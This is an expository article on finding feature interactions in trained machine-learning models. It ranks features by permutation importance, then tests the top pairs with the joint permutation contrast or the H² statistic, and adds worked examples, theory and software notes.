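# Finding Feature Interactions in Trained Models by Screening on Permutation Importance

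## Interactions, permutation importance and the cost of testing every pair

A feature is an input variable of a model, and two features interact when the effect of one on the model's output depends on the value of the other. For example, drug and age interact if the model predicts that the drug lowers blood pressure in young patients but not in old ones. Analysts look for interactions in trained models to explain and check them, or to copy what a complicated model has learned into a simpler one that people can read. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) gives the example of car insurance. If a tariff adds up a separate charge for each feature, the insurer also needs a joint term for vehicle age and brand, because the effect of vehicle age on claims varies by brand.

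Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the search for feature interactions to nineteenth-century crop experiments at Rothamsted and to Ronald Fisher's analysis of variance in the 1920s, which compares group averages to detect interacting pairs. Neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote or average their outputs) learn interactions without anyone specifying them, so an analyst has to test the fitted model to find them. This is usually done one pair at a time, which takes a great many tests when there are many features. A common shortcut is to rank the features by permutation importance, the rise in a model's error when one feature's values are randomly shuffled, and to test only the pairs near the top of the ranking.

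### What counts as an interaction

Gao and Sun illustrate the definition with two small tables of predictions, which differ in a single cell.

| | Additive: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ | Interaction: x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | Effect of raising x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | +20 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | +20 | 90 | 110 | +20 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 | 70 | 130 | +60 |

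Every number in the additive table is 100, minus 0, 10 or 30 depending on x₁, plus 0 or 20 depending on x₂. The effect of x₁ is not linear, but additivity doesn't require it to be. In the other table, raising x₂ adds 60 in the last row. No separate adjustments for x₁ and x₂ can reproduce all six numbers in that table, and this departure from additivity is the interaction.

A main effect is the part of a feature's effect that does not depend on the other features. If the three rows are equally common, the main effect of x₂ in the second table is the average of 20, 20 and 60, or about 33. To isolate the interaction, Gao and Sun subtract from each cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add back the overall mean. This leaves all zeros in the additive table, and values of about ±7 in the first two rows of the second table and ±13 in the last. Changing the one cell therefore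 changed the main effect as well as creating an interaction, and the split between the two depends on how common each row is.

More generally, features j and k do not interact if the model can be written as a sum of two functions, one that ignores x_j and one that ignores x_k (Friedman and Popescu, 2008, *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*). Otherwise they interact, whether or not the model multiplies them. Tsang and colleagues give sin(x₁ + x₂) as an example. Three or more features can also interact jointly, and then every pair among them interacts.

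A feature can have a strong interaction and no main effect at all. Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated data from the formula

y = 3x₁ − 6x₂ + 12x₂·[x₃ ≥ 0] + noise,

where the bracket equals 1 if x₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and each feature is uniform between −1 and 1. The slope of x₂ is −6 in one half of the data and +6 in the other. When they fitted a random forest to 1,000 rows and plotted its average prediction against x₂, the curve was almost flat. The average effect of x₃ cancels in the same way, because x₂ is positive as often as negative. An interaction between features that have no main effects is a pure interaction, and it is the obvious worry for any method that looks at features one at a time.

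### In the data, in the model, or large enough to matter

Asking whether two features interact can mean any of three things, and the answers often differ: whether they interact in the process that produced the data, whether they interact in one model fitted to those data, or whether the interaction is large enough to matter.

A model can fail to learn an interaction that the data contain. In *Permutation-based identification of important biomarkers for complex diseases via machine learning models*, Mi, Zou and colleagues (2021) generated an outcome from 100 features, two of which entered only as a product. Both had mean zero, so the interaction was pure, and a permutation test could flag either feature only if the model had learned the product. With 1,000 rows and uncorrelated features, the test flagged both features in all 100 runs on a neural network. On a random forest, it flagged one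 in 26% of runs and the other in 39%. Mi and colleagues attributed the forest's lower rates to the way trees split the data, which handles such terms poorly. With 5,000 rows, the forest's rate rose to 98% for each feature. A search for interactions in the forests trained on 1,000 rows would often have found none, which would have been roughly correct for those forests.

A fitted model can also contain interactions that are absent from the true function. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, applied an interaction measure to an additive function and got exactly zero for every pair. When applied to models fitted to noisy samples from that function, the same measure gave spurious interactions as large as 7% of the output's standard deviation in a random forest and 2% in a neural network. Gao and Sun argue that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair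 because it also fits noise. They therefore train another model on separate rows and check which patterns recur. In French motor insurance data, the strongest pair in their first model was vehicle age and brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of its pattern. The second model reproduced only 3% of the pattern for vehicle age and region, which ranked fifth. Recurrence is good evidence that a pattern isn't noise, but two models can also share an artefact, for instance when features are correlated.

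Judging interactions by size requires a threshold. Oh lets the user set the smallest relevant effect, while Gao and Sun call an interaction material if it moves predictions by at least 2% of their spread. The choice greatly affects how well a method appears to perform. In a standard set of ten test functions, 104 pairs of features are labelled as interacting because they share a term in the formula. Forty of them fall below the 2% threshold, and two of those have no interaction over the range of the data. Gao and Sun's method, run on a neural network, found 66% of the labelled pairs on average, but it found every pair above the threshold. A claim that a method misses a third of interactions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard its author used.

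### Permutation importance, step by step

To compute permutation importance, an analyst takes a fitted model and a table of data, preferably rows that played no part in training, and records the model's error. The next step is to shuffle one column at random. Each row keeps its own values for all the other features but receives this one from some other row, which breaks the link between the feature and the outcome while leaving the feature's overall distribution alone. The analyst then measures the error of the same model again, with no retraining. One shuffle may be lucky or unlucky, so the usual practice is to repeat it several times and average:

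PI_j = average error with feature j shuffled − error on the intact data.

When a higher score is better, as with accuracy, a feature's importance is the fall in the score when that feature is shuffled. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with a linear model of diabetes data. The model's R² (the share of variance explained) on held-out rows is 0.356. Shuffling each feature thirty times lowers R² by an average of 0.204 for a blood measurement labelled s5, 0.176 for body mass index, 0.088 for blood pressure and 0.056 for sex. According to the manual, these figures describe one particular model, and a feature of low importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

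Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) to understand the "interaction of variables" behind a forest's accuracy, and called the method "only a beginning". Each tree in a forest trains on a random sample of the rows. Breiman shuffled a feature in the rows that a tree had not seen, passed those rows down the tree, and compared the forest's misclassification rate with the unshuffled rate. In one example, a forest predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling a single vote tripled the error, but this could not show whether the vote was predictive by itself or only in combination with others. Breiman then trained a forest on that vote alone and got an error of 4.3%, about the same as with all 16, which showed that the vote was predictive without the others.

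According to SAS's software manual *The HPFOREST Procedure*, Breiman and Cutler stopped using misclassification as the error measure in 2003 because it was too volatile with many variables. They recommended the margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class instead. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the method to any model that returns predictions by shuffling the inputs to the whole model rather than to each tree. Their measure, "model reliance", can be a difference or a ratio; a ratio of 2 means that shuffling the feature doubles the error. They average over every way of giving one row's value to another row instead of using one random shuffle.

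Fisher and colleagues also stress that several models may predict almost equally well while relying on different features, and they propose reporting the range of importance across all the good models in a class. This is a problem for anyone who uses importance to decide where to look for interactions, because a feature near the bottom of one model's ranking may be near the top of another's, even when the two models are equally accurate.

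### Why one score cannot identify an interaction

Molnar and colleagues list as a pitfall that permutation importance combines a feature's own effect with all its interactions. Their formula shows how completely these can be mixed when a model has learned it exactly and the error is mean squared error.

- Shuffling x₁ swaps each value for an unrelated draw. The average squared gap between two such draws is 2/3 and the slope is 3, so the error rises by 9 × 2/3 = 6.
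- Shuffling x₂ does the same with a slope of 6 or −6, and the error rises by 36 × 2/3 = 24.
- Shuffling x₃ reverses the slope of x₂ in half the rows, which moves those predictions by 12x₂. The average of x₂² is 1/3, so the error rises by ½ × 144 × 1/3 = 24.

A different model, 3x₁ + 6x₂ + 6x₃, is purely additive, but its three importances are also 6, 24 and 24. An analyst could not tell from the scores alone that x₂ and x₃ have only main effects in one model and only an interaction in the other, let alone which features interact with each other.

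Shuffling features together does distinguish the two models. When all three columns are shuffled at once, the additive model's error rises by 54, the sum of its scores. The interacting model's error rises by only 30, because the sum of its scores counts the interaction twice, once under each partner. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) lists this failure to add up as a disadvantage of permutation importance.

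Screening can work, though, because permutation importance combines main effects and interactions. Screening by main effects alone would score x₂ and x₃ at zero and discard them, whereas permutation importance ranks them first. Other importance measures can also pick up interactions. In a simulation in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025), length of credit history scored 7.56 on SHAP importance, which averages the size of a feature's contributions to individual predictions. After retraining on a version of the data without its interaction partner, it scored only 0.44, so nearly all of its importance had depended on the partner.

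### The number of pairs

With p features there are p(p−1)/2 pairs. Ten features give 45 pairs, fifty give 1,225 and a thousand give 499,500. The number of triples grows faster, reaching 19,600 for fifty features and about 166 million for a thousand.

How much this matters depends on the test. Gao and Sun's procedure sets the two features of a pair to every combination of 12 values each, which takes 144 predictions per pair for every row of data. With fifty features and 3,000 rows, ranking the pairs takes about 530 million predictions, against 4.5 million for permutation importance with thirty shuffles per feature. The whole procedure, including the check on a second model, still runs in about four minutes on one graphics processor. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to screen a table of fifty features when the test only queries the model. It is a much stronger reason when the test retrains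 the model. Gao and Sun estimate that one common kind of retraining test would need about 63,000 refits, or five days on the same machine, to retain three interactions among the 1,225 pairs. With a thousand features, even the quick procedure would take more than a day if the time per pair stayed the same.

Besides taking time, testing every combination separately raises the risk of false positives, as Tsang and colleagues point out. At the conventional 5% level, 1,225 tests on data with no interactions would yield about 61 false positives, and 499,500 tests would yield about 25,000. Statistical corrections can reduce these numbers, but they require stronger evidence for every pair, including those that really interact, so testing fewer pairs helps by allowing a milder correction.

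Friedman and Popescu recommended testing fewer pairs in 2008, remarking that only features with global relevance to the model, often a small subset, need to be considered for interactions. They meant relevance as measured by an importance score built from the rules in their own kind of model, but the same reasoning applies directly to permutation importance. An analyst who keeps the top ten of fifty features tests 45 pairs and leaves 1,180 untested. Whether that is sensible depends on what the analyst misses by not testing the rest.

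## How a two-stage screen works, step by step

A two-stage screen needs a fitted model and a table of rows that played no part in its training. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Compute the permutation importance PI_j of each of the p features.
2. Sort the features by PI_j and keep the top k, or every feature above a threshold.
3. For each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs of kept features, compute a statistic that measures how strongly the two interact.
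4. Report the pairs for which that statistic is large enough.

Held-out rows matter because a model can use an irrelevant feature to memorise noise in its training data. Shuffling that feature in the training rows would raise the error, so the irrelevant feature might take one of the k places from a feature that helps predict new cases.

The time the screen saves depends on the pair statistic. The fastest one takes a single model run per pair, on a table with both columns shuffled, so with p features and a cutoff of k, each round of shuffles takes p + k(k−1)/2 runs. With fifty features and a cutoff of ten, that is 50 + 45 = 95 runs, compared with 50 + 1,225 = 1,275 for testing every pair. With a thousand features and the same cutoff, it is 1,045 runs compared with 500,500.

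A stricter cutoff eventually saves little time, because the analyst still has to shuffle every feature to get the ranking. The pair tests take about as long as the ranking when k is near √(2p), which is 10 for 50 features and about 45 for 1,000. Lowering k further can cut the total time by at most half, and it leaves more pairs untested.

### A worked example

Suppose that five independent features each take the values +1 and −1 with equal chance, and that the outcome is exactly

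f = 3x₁ + 3x₂ + 3x₃ + 2x₄x₅.

The first three features have only main effects. The other two have a pure interaction. Raising x₄ from −1 to +1 adds 4 to the outcome when x₅ is +1 and subtracts 4 when x₅ is −1, so the average effect of x₄ is zero. Suppose also that the model has learned this formula perfectly, so its mean squared error, the measure the analyst uses, is zero on the intact data.

Shuffling x₁ flips its sign in about half the rows. Each flip moves the prediction by 6 and makes the squared error in that row 36, so the average squared error rises by 18, which is the importance of x₁. The same is true of x₂ and x₃. Flipping x₄ or x₅ moves the prediction by 4, which gives a squared error of 16 in half the rows and an importance of 8.

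Features x₁, x₂ and x₃ therefore rank highest with 18 each, followed by x₄ and x₅ with 8 each. An analyst who keeps the top three tests three pairs, none of which interacts, and misses the model's only interaction, between x₄ and x₅. A better pair test would not help, because that pair is never tested. This problem is called masking, and it occurs here because the strong main effects of other features push the interacting features down the ranking.

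With a cutoff of five, the screen finds the interaction. But there are only five features, so it tests all ten pairs and the ranking doesn't reduce the number of tests. If the table also contained 45 features that the model ignores, they would all score zero, and x₄ and x₅ would still rank fourth and fifth. The screen would then find the interaction with the same cutoff by testing ten of the 1,225 pairs.

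### The joint permutation contrast

The pair statistic can use the same shuffling as the ranking. *Permutation importance of feature interaction*, a thread on the forum of the machine-learning course fast.ai, derives one from a simple observation: the forum post points out that shuffling a feature destroys its interactions as well as its own effect. The product x₄x₅ becomes useless for prediction if either x₄ or x₅ is wrong. Let A_j be the rise in error from losing feature j's main effect, and B_jk the rise from losing the interaction between j and k. Then

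PI_j = A_j + B_jk

PI_k = A_k + B_jk

PI_jk = A_j + A_k + B_jk

where PI_jk is the rise in error from shuffling both features. The two single importances count the interaction twice and the joint importance counts it once, so subtracting leaves the interaction alone:

PI_j + PI_k − PI_jk = B_jk.

This is the joint permutation contrast. Shuffling both x₄ and x₅ changes the sign of their product in half the rows, just as shuffling one of them does, so their joint importance is also 8 and the contrast is 8 + 8 − 8 = 8. Shuffling x₁ and x₂ together raises the error by 36, the sum of their separate importances, so the contrast is zero. The contrasts for all ten pairs are as follows.

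| Pairs | PI_j + PI_k | PI_jk | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of x₁, x₂, x₃ (three pairs) | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| One of x₁, x₂, x₃ with x₄ or x₅ (six pairs) | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| x₄ with x₅ | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The subtraction is essential because ranking pairs by PI_jk itself would put the only interacting pair in the table last. *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?* (Wright, Ziegler and König, 2016) describes an earlier measure for random forests that ranks pairs this way.

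The equations leave out interactions with other features, but these mostly cancel. If the formula had a term in x₁x₄, shuffling x₄ would destroy it whether or not x₅ was shuffled, so the term would add the same amount to PI₄ and to the joint importance of x₄ and x₅. A three-way term such as x₃x₄x₅ would not cancel, because shuffling x₄, x₅ or both destroys it. A positive contrast can therefore come from an interaction among x₄, x₅ and a third feature.

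A more serious limitation is that the equations assume losses add up. They do for squared error when the features are independent, but not for every measure of error. Many analysts prefer the root mean squared error because it has the same units as the outcome. On that scale, shuffling x₁ or x₂ raises the error by √18, or about 4.24, and shuffling both raises it by 6. The contrast is then 2.49 for this additive pair and 2.83 for the interacting pair, x₄ and x₅, so an analyst would have little reason to report one and not the other. Taking the square root doesn't affect the ranking stage, because it leaves the order of the features unchanged. The forum post measures performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and losses of AUC need not add up either.

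The contrast measures error, so an interaction raises it only to the extent that the interaction helps the model predict. If the true term is 2x₄x₅ and the model has learned b·x₄x₅, the contrast is 4b, so a model that has learned the interaction at half strength (b = 1) gets 4 instead of 8. If the true function had no such term, the contrast and the importances of x₄ and x₅ would all average zero on held-out rows, however large b was. The ranking would therefore tend to discard features that interact only because the model has fitted noise.

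Ishwaran (2007), in *Variable importance in binary regression trees and forests*, studied the same difference for random forests, with the sign reversed. In one simulation, two of the fifteen possible pairs interacted. With the sign used here, their contrasts averaged 7.65 and 1.43 over 100 datasets, and the other thirteen were all within 0.15 of zero.

Contrasts can also be negative. In a forest that predicted ozone levels in New York, shuffling temperature and wind speed together raised the error by 0.706, more than the 0.600 obtained by adding their separate importances. Ishwaran attributes this to correlated features competing for places in the trees. If half the trees use one feature and half use the other, shuffling one affects half the trees, while shuffling both affects all of them. A large negative contrast may therefore reflect correlation, which could also hide a real interaction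 by moving a positive contrast towards zero.

### The H² statistic

The other common pair statistic, from Friedman and Popescu, is computed from the model's predictions without using the outcome. It is based on partial dependence, which is the model's average prediction when one or two features are set to chosen values and the rest keep their observed values. For example, to find the partial dependence on age at 40, an analyst sets age to 40 in every row, runs the model and averages the predictions.

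Let F_j be the partial dependence on feature j and F_jk the partial dependence on j and k together, each shifted to have a mean of zero. If the two features do not interact, F_jk is simply F_j plus F_k. H² measures how far this fails, with i running over the rows of the data:

H²_jk = Σᵢ [F_jk(x_ij, x_ik) − F_j(x_ij) − F_k(x_ik)]² / Σᵢ [F_jk(x_ij, x_ik)]².

H² is the share of the pair's joint partial-dependence variation that is not additive. In the worked example, F₄ and F₅ are zero everywhere and the joint function is 2x₄x₅, so H² is 1 for x₄ and x₅. For x₁ and x₂, the joint function is 3x₁ + 3x₂, which is the sum of the two separate functions, so H² is 0.

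H² measures the interaction's share of a pair's joint variation, not its size, so ranking by H² can change the order of the pairs. Suppose the formula also contained 2x₁x₂, an interaction as large as the one between x₄ and x₅. The contrast would be 8 for both pairs. H² would still be 1 for x₄ and x₅, but only 4/22, or 0.18, for x₁ and x₂, because their main effects account for most of their joint variation. To find the most influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model's predictions instead. hstats' *Pairwise Interaction Strength*, a manual page for an R package that computes these statistics, recommends the square root of the average squared departure from additivity, without dividing by any measure of variation. That gives 2 for both pairs, in the units of the prediction.

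H² also describes only the model. If the model has learned a term in x₄x₅ from noise, H² is 1 for that pair even though the contrast averages zero. H² is therefore better for finding out what a model computes, while the contrast is better for finding out which interactions improve its predictions on new data.

The two also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Computing F_jk at the values found in each of n rows requires averaging over n rows each time, which takes n² predictions. With 3,000 rows, that is 9 million predictions per pair. Thirty joint shuffles of the same table take 90,000, a hundredth as many. According to the forum post, too, the computation for H² grows with the square of the number of rows, while the computation for the contrast grows with the square of the number of features but only in proportion to the number of rows.

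Screening therefore saves far more time with H². On 3,000 rows, computing the joint functions for all 1,225 pairs of fifty features would take about 11 billion predictions, compared with 405 million for the 45 pairs among ten features. Screening first also helps because H² can be large for features that barely affect the output. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) describes a boosted-tree model in which the two highest H² values belonged to pairs of irrelevant features.

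### Deciding which pairs to report

In the worked example, pairs that do not interact have a true contrast of exactly zero, but estimates from a finite table are noisy. With 1,000 rows and one round of separate shuffles, the estimated contrast for the additive pair x₁ and x₂ has a standard deviation of about 1.6. Averaging thirty rounds reduces this to about 0.6. Further rounds hardly help, because most of the remaining noise comes from chance correlation between the two columns in those rows, which only more rows would reduce. An interaction between x₄ and x₅ with a contrast of 8 stands out against noise of this size. If the formula also contained 0.5x₁x₂, that interaction would add only 0.5 to the contrast for x₁ and x₂, and the analyst could easily miss it.

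Instead of fixing a smallest relevant size, the analyst can set the threshold by finding out how large the statistic tends to be when there are no interactions. Friedman and Popescu do this by creating artificial data:

- They fit an additive model to the real data, for example with trees that split only once, and record its residuals, the differences between the outcomes and its predictions.
- They shuffle the residuals across rows and add them to the additive model's predictions. This gives an artificial outcome that has realistic noise but no interactions, while the features stay as they were.
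- They train a full model on the artificial outcome, using the same settings as for the original model, and compute the interaction statistics.

Repeating this many times gives a range of values that noise and associations among the features can produce without any true interaction. A pair counts as interacting if its value in the original model is well above that range. The procedure applies to any model and any pair statistic, including the contrast.

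However, each repetition trains a new model, and screening does not reduce that training time. A hundred repetitions require a hundred training runs whether the analyst tests 45 pairs or 1,225. For a large neural network, this step could take much longer than all the others combined.

### Software

The screen exists in several forms, which differ mainly in how they choose the features to pair.

The plainest proposal, from a reply in the fast.ai thread, is to shuffle each feature alone, rank the features by importance, and then shuffle pairs only among the top k. The original poster instead suggests training a second set of trees only two splits deep, seeing which pairs they use most, and testing those pairs on the full model. This could find pairs of features that rank low individually, although trees often struggle to find pure interactions.

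For random forests, the find.interaction function in the R package randomForestSRC carries out most of these steps. According to randomForestSRC's *Find Interactions Between Pairs of Variables*, the function sorts features by importance by default, and its nvar option limits how many it pairs. One example in the manual sets nvar to 8, which leaves 28 pairs. For each pair, the function compares the joint importance, labelled "Paired", with the sum of the single importances, labelled "Additive". This difference is the joint permutation contrast with its sign reversed, so it is normally negative for a real interaction. The manual gives no threshold but advises following up large differences in either direction if both features have reasonably large importances of their own, which amounts to a second screen by eye.

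Several of the function's settings can catch users out:

- By default it does not use permutation importance to test pairs. It looks instead at how close to the top of the trees the two features split the data, and users have to select the method "vimp" to get the joint comparison.
- It runs the comparison only once unless the user asks for more repetitions. Ishwaran averaged over 1,000 repetitions, each with a newly trained forest.
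- It can sort the features only if the forest was grown with its importance scores stored. Otherwise nvar keeps whichever features come first in the table.

hstats computes H² for any model that returns predictions. To keep the cost down, it uses a random sample of 500 rows by default, which means 250,000 predictions per pair instead of millions, at the price of less stable estimates. The package also computes permutation importance, and *Interactions* (2023), a post on Michael's and Christian's Blog, gives as a reason for including it that it can help "to select features for calculating H-statistics".

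By default, though, the package ranks features differently. hstats' *Calculate Interaction Statistics* describes measuring how much of the variation in the model's predictions comes from each feature's interactions, then keeping the five features with the largest share. In the worked example, x₄ and x₅ would each score 4/31, or 13%, and the other three would score zero, so keeping only two features would still find the pair. The tutorial for flashlight, an older package by the same developer, takes the same approach but keeps four features. Oh keeps twelve, using a related score.

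Permutation importance is faster to compute than H statistics. The blog post reports timings for both on a model of Miami house prices with seven features. Ten shuffles of every feature on about 2,700 rows took about 0.15 seconds, while the H statistics took about 3 seconds on only 500 rows. Either is quick enough with seven features, but the difference could determine which ranking is practical to compute with a thousand features and a slower model.

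### Choosing the cutoff

Analysts can set either the number of features to keep or a minimum importance. In the fifty-feature version of the worked example, keeping every feature that clearly scores above zero would select exactly the right five. Keeping only those with at least half the top score would select three, because 8 is 44% of 18, and would miss the interaction. A low threshold is less likely to miss interactions, but it doesn't limit the amount of computation. If a model makes slight use of hundreds of features, most of them may pass.

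A fixed k makes the computing time predictable. One option, suggested in hstats, is to pair about √p of the p features, which keeps the number of pairs roughly proportional to the number of features. With 50 features, that means pairing about seven, which gives 21 pairs. Another option is to choose k from the available time. An analyst with time for 5,000 joint runs can pair 100 features, which form 4,950 pairs. Available time seems a better basis for choosing k than a visible drop in the ranking. In the worked example, importance drops sharply after the third feature, and cutting there loses the only interaction.

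Whatever the rule, noise can affect which features pass the cutoff. With 1,000 rows, a single shuffle gives x₁ an importance of 18 with a standard deviation of about 0.6, and x₄ an importance of 8 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Noise of that size will not move x₄ above x₁. But x₄ and x₅ have the same true importance, so chance determines which ranks fourth. An analyst who keeps four features will keep only one of the two and miss their interaction every time.

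Repeating the shuffles shows how large this noise is. By default, flashlight shuffles each feature once and reports no standard errors, but it provides them if the user requests more repetitions. These standard errors cover only the randomness of the shuffling. Using different held-out rows or retraining the model from a different starting point could change the ranking more than reshuffling would.

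Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed a test of whether the k highest-scoring features are really the top k. The set passes only if no discarded feature could have a higher true score than a kept one, given how much the scores vary from sample to sample. The order within the set does not matter, which suits a screen because all the kept features go on to the next stage. They also give a version that keeps drawing samples until the set passes. Their framework covers permutation importance, although they ran their experiments on SHAP and on LIME, which explains individual predictions by fitting a simple model around each one.

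In the worked example, a set of four would almost never pass, a sign that the cutoff falls between two equally important features. The top three would pass easily but would still be the wrong features to pair. The test can show that a ranking is stable, but not that the interacting features are near the top.

The test assumes that the scores are independent and roughly normally distributed. Chen, Tang and Allen (2025) object in *Top-k Feature Importance Ranking* that real scores rarely meet these conditions, especially when features are correlated. Goldwasser and Hooker acknowledge that some scores are mildly correlated, but report that their procedures remained valid in experiments and were, if anything, too cautious.

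Chen and colleagues also argue that estimating every feature's importance with equal precision is wasteful when only the top few matter. They instead train many small models, each on a random subset of the rows and features, and average each feature's rank across the models. They then discard the lower-ranked half of the features and repeat the process with the rest, so most of the effort goes into the features that are hardest to separate.

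This is a sensible way to rank features that are useful by themselves, but it could work badly for pure interactions. In a model without x₅, x₄ is no more useful than noise. If each small model in the first round gets ten of the fifty features, only 9 in 49 (about 18%) of the models with x₄ will also have x₅, so the procedure may discard x₄ before the two features have appeared together in many models.

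## Theory: which interactions a permutation ranking keeps and which it can miss

In the five-feature example, a cutoff of three discards both features of the model's only interaction. How often a screen fails in this way depends on what permutation importance measures. If the features are independent, the model is accurate and the analyst uses squared error, a feature's importance is exactly twice the variance it contributes to the output through its main effect and all its interactions. A screen with the right kind of cutoff then cannot discard a large interaction, although it can when these conditions fail.

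### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The functional ANOVA decomposition writes a model as a constant, plus a function of each feature, plus a function of each pair, and so on:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k) + Σ f_jkl(x_j, x_k, x_l) + …

The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect f_j is the average output at a given value of x_j, minus f₀. The pair term f_jk is the average output at given values of both features, minus f₀ and both main effects. Terms for more features are defined the same way, by subtracting the terms for all smaller subsets of those features. According to *GRANITE* (2026), any model whose output has finite variance can be split this way if its features are independent.

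For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent, each is 1 in half the rows and 0 in the rest, and the model outputs 4x₁x₂. The average output is 1. It is 2 in rows where x₁ is 1 and 0 in rows where x₁ is 0, so the main effect of x₁ is +1 or −1. By symmetry, the same is true of x₂. Subtracting the average and both main effects leaves an interaction term of +1 when the two features are equal and −1 when they differ. The single product 4x₁x₂ therefore has two main effects and an interaction, each with a variance of 1.

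Let V_S be the variance of the term for a set of features S, so V_jk is the variance due to the interaction between j and k alone. If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the output. The total effect T_j is the sum of V_S over every set that contains feature j. According to *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024), Homma and Saltelli proposed this measure in 1996 because an index of main effects leaves out interactions. In the example, each feature has a total effect of 2, half from its main effect and half from the interaction.

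### Why permutation importance is twice the total effect

The derivation assumes independent features, squared error, and a model that equals the conditional mean, which is the average outcome among all cases with the same feature values. It has three steps:

1. The outcome is then f(x) plus noise that averages zero whatever the features are. The noise adds the same amount to the error before and after shuffling, so PI_j is just the average squared change in the prediction.
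2. Hold the other features fixed. The original prediction and the shuffled one are now two independent draws from the same distribution, and the average squared gap between two such draws is twice their variance.
3. With the other features fixed, only the terms that contain x_j can vary. Averaged over the rows, their variance is T_j.

Therefore PI_j = 2T_j. In the five-feature example, 3x₁ has a variance of 9 and 2x₄x₅ has a variance of 4, so the importances are 18 and 8, matching the values found earlier by counting sign flips. Because the conditional mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, the derivation also covers such outcomes if the model predicts probabilities and the analyst uses squared error, but not if the analyst uses AUC.

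*MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021) proves a version of this result for forests and credits Gregorutti with making the connection in 2015. With independent features and enough training data, both the importance that scikit-learn computes for a forest and Breiman's original tree-by-tree version approach 2T_j. One option in randomForestSRC shuffles the feature separately for each tree and combines the trees' predictions before measuring the error. That version approaches T_j, so a threshold chosen for one program can be wrong by a factor of two in another. The R package randomForest divides the score by its standard deviation, so the result no longer corresponds to a variance.

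The proof requires the trees to converge to the right function. Bénard and colleagues warn that standard trees may not do this when the function contains interactions, because each split is chosen greedily. The theorem is therefore least secure for forests when there are interactions, which are what the screen is meant to find.

### What a threshold guarantees and a top-k cutoff does not

An interaction's variance is part of the total effect of each of its features, so V_jk cannot exceed T_j or T_k. If V_jk is at least τ, both features have total effects of at least τ and therefore importances of at least 2τ. Keeping every feature with PI_j ≥ 2τ thus retains every pair with V_jk ≥ τ.

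An absolute threshold avoids masking because it tests each feature's importance regardless of how the other features rank. In the five-feature example, a threshold of 8 keeps x₄ and x₅, and would still keep them if the model contained 300x₁ instead of 3x₁.

The threshold τ also limits how many features pass. The sum of all total effects counts each term's variance once for every feature in the term. If no term involves more than q features, this sum is at most q·Var(f), so at most q·Var(f)/τ features can have a total effect of τ or more. If the model has no interactions beyond pairs and τ is 1% of the output's variance, at most 200 features pass, however many the table has. Those 200 features form 19,900 pairs, compared with 499,500 for a table of 1,000 features.

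Usually far fewer features will pass, because the limit is reached only if all the variance comes from interactions and the passing features share it equally. In the five-feature example, the limit is 2 × 31/4, or 15 features after rounding down, and five pass. For some models, q is known. A sum of trees that split at most three times on the way to any leaf cannot contain a term with more than three features. A neural network usually has no such restriction on its terms, so many features may pass, but the guarantee that the pair is among them doesn't depend on q.

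A top-k cutoff has no such guarantee, because a feature's rank depends on the other features. If ten features have main effects slightly stronger than an interaction, they fill the top ten, and the screen misses an interaction that accounts for about an eleventh of the variance. After ranking the features, however, the analyst can calculate an upper limit on the size of any missed interaction. Every untested pair includes at least one discarded feature, so its V_jk is at most half the highest discarded importance. With a cutoff of three in the five-feature example, this limit is 8/2 = 4, or 13% of the variance, which equals the size of the missed interaction. An analyst who finds that limit too large can keep more features.

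The sum of the importances also indicates how much interaction the whole model contains. In an additive model the importances sum to 2·Var(f), and interactions raise the sum. Half the excess over 2·Var(f) is an upper limit on V_jk for any pair. In the five-feature example, the importances sum to 70 and 2·Var(f) is 62, so no pair can have a V_jk above 4. If there is almost no excess, an analyst could reasonably stop before testing any pairs, provided the features are close to independent and the estimates are precise.

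### Screens that rely on main effects

Many interaction searches look for main effects first. They rely on heredity, the assumption that interacting features also have main effects. *Univariate-Guided Interaction Modeling* (Echarghaoui and Tibshirani, 2025) calls this assumption hierarchy and distinguishes a strong form, in which both features have main effects, from a weak form, in which at least one does. *Approaches when Complete Enumeration is Practically Impossible*, a section of Kuhn and Johnson's online textbook, applies the strong form to house prices in Ames, Iowa. A regression without interactions selected 12 features, which left 66 pairs to examine.

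The difference matters most for pure interactions. If the outcome is x₁x₂, where each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, both main effects are zero and a search based on heredity discards both features. But each feature has a total effect of 1 and therefore a permutation importance of 2. Kuhn and Johnson recommend pairing the features with the highest importance in a forest because tree models use the features of an important interaction repeatedly. The inequality PI_j ≥ 2V_jk makes that intuition precise for models that have learned the interaction.

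Echarghaoui and Tibshirani report two classical arguments for heredity. McCullagh and Nelder argue that the absence of a main effect can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. For example, replacing x₂ with x₂ + c in the formula x₁x₂ adds a term cx₁. Cox argues that large main effects are more likely than small ones to come with appreciable interactions.

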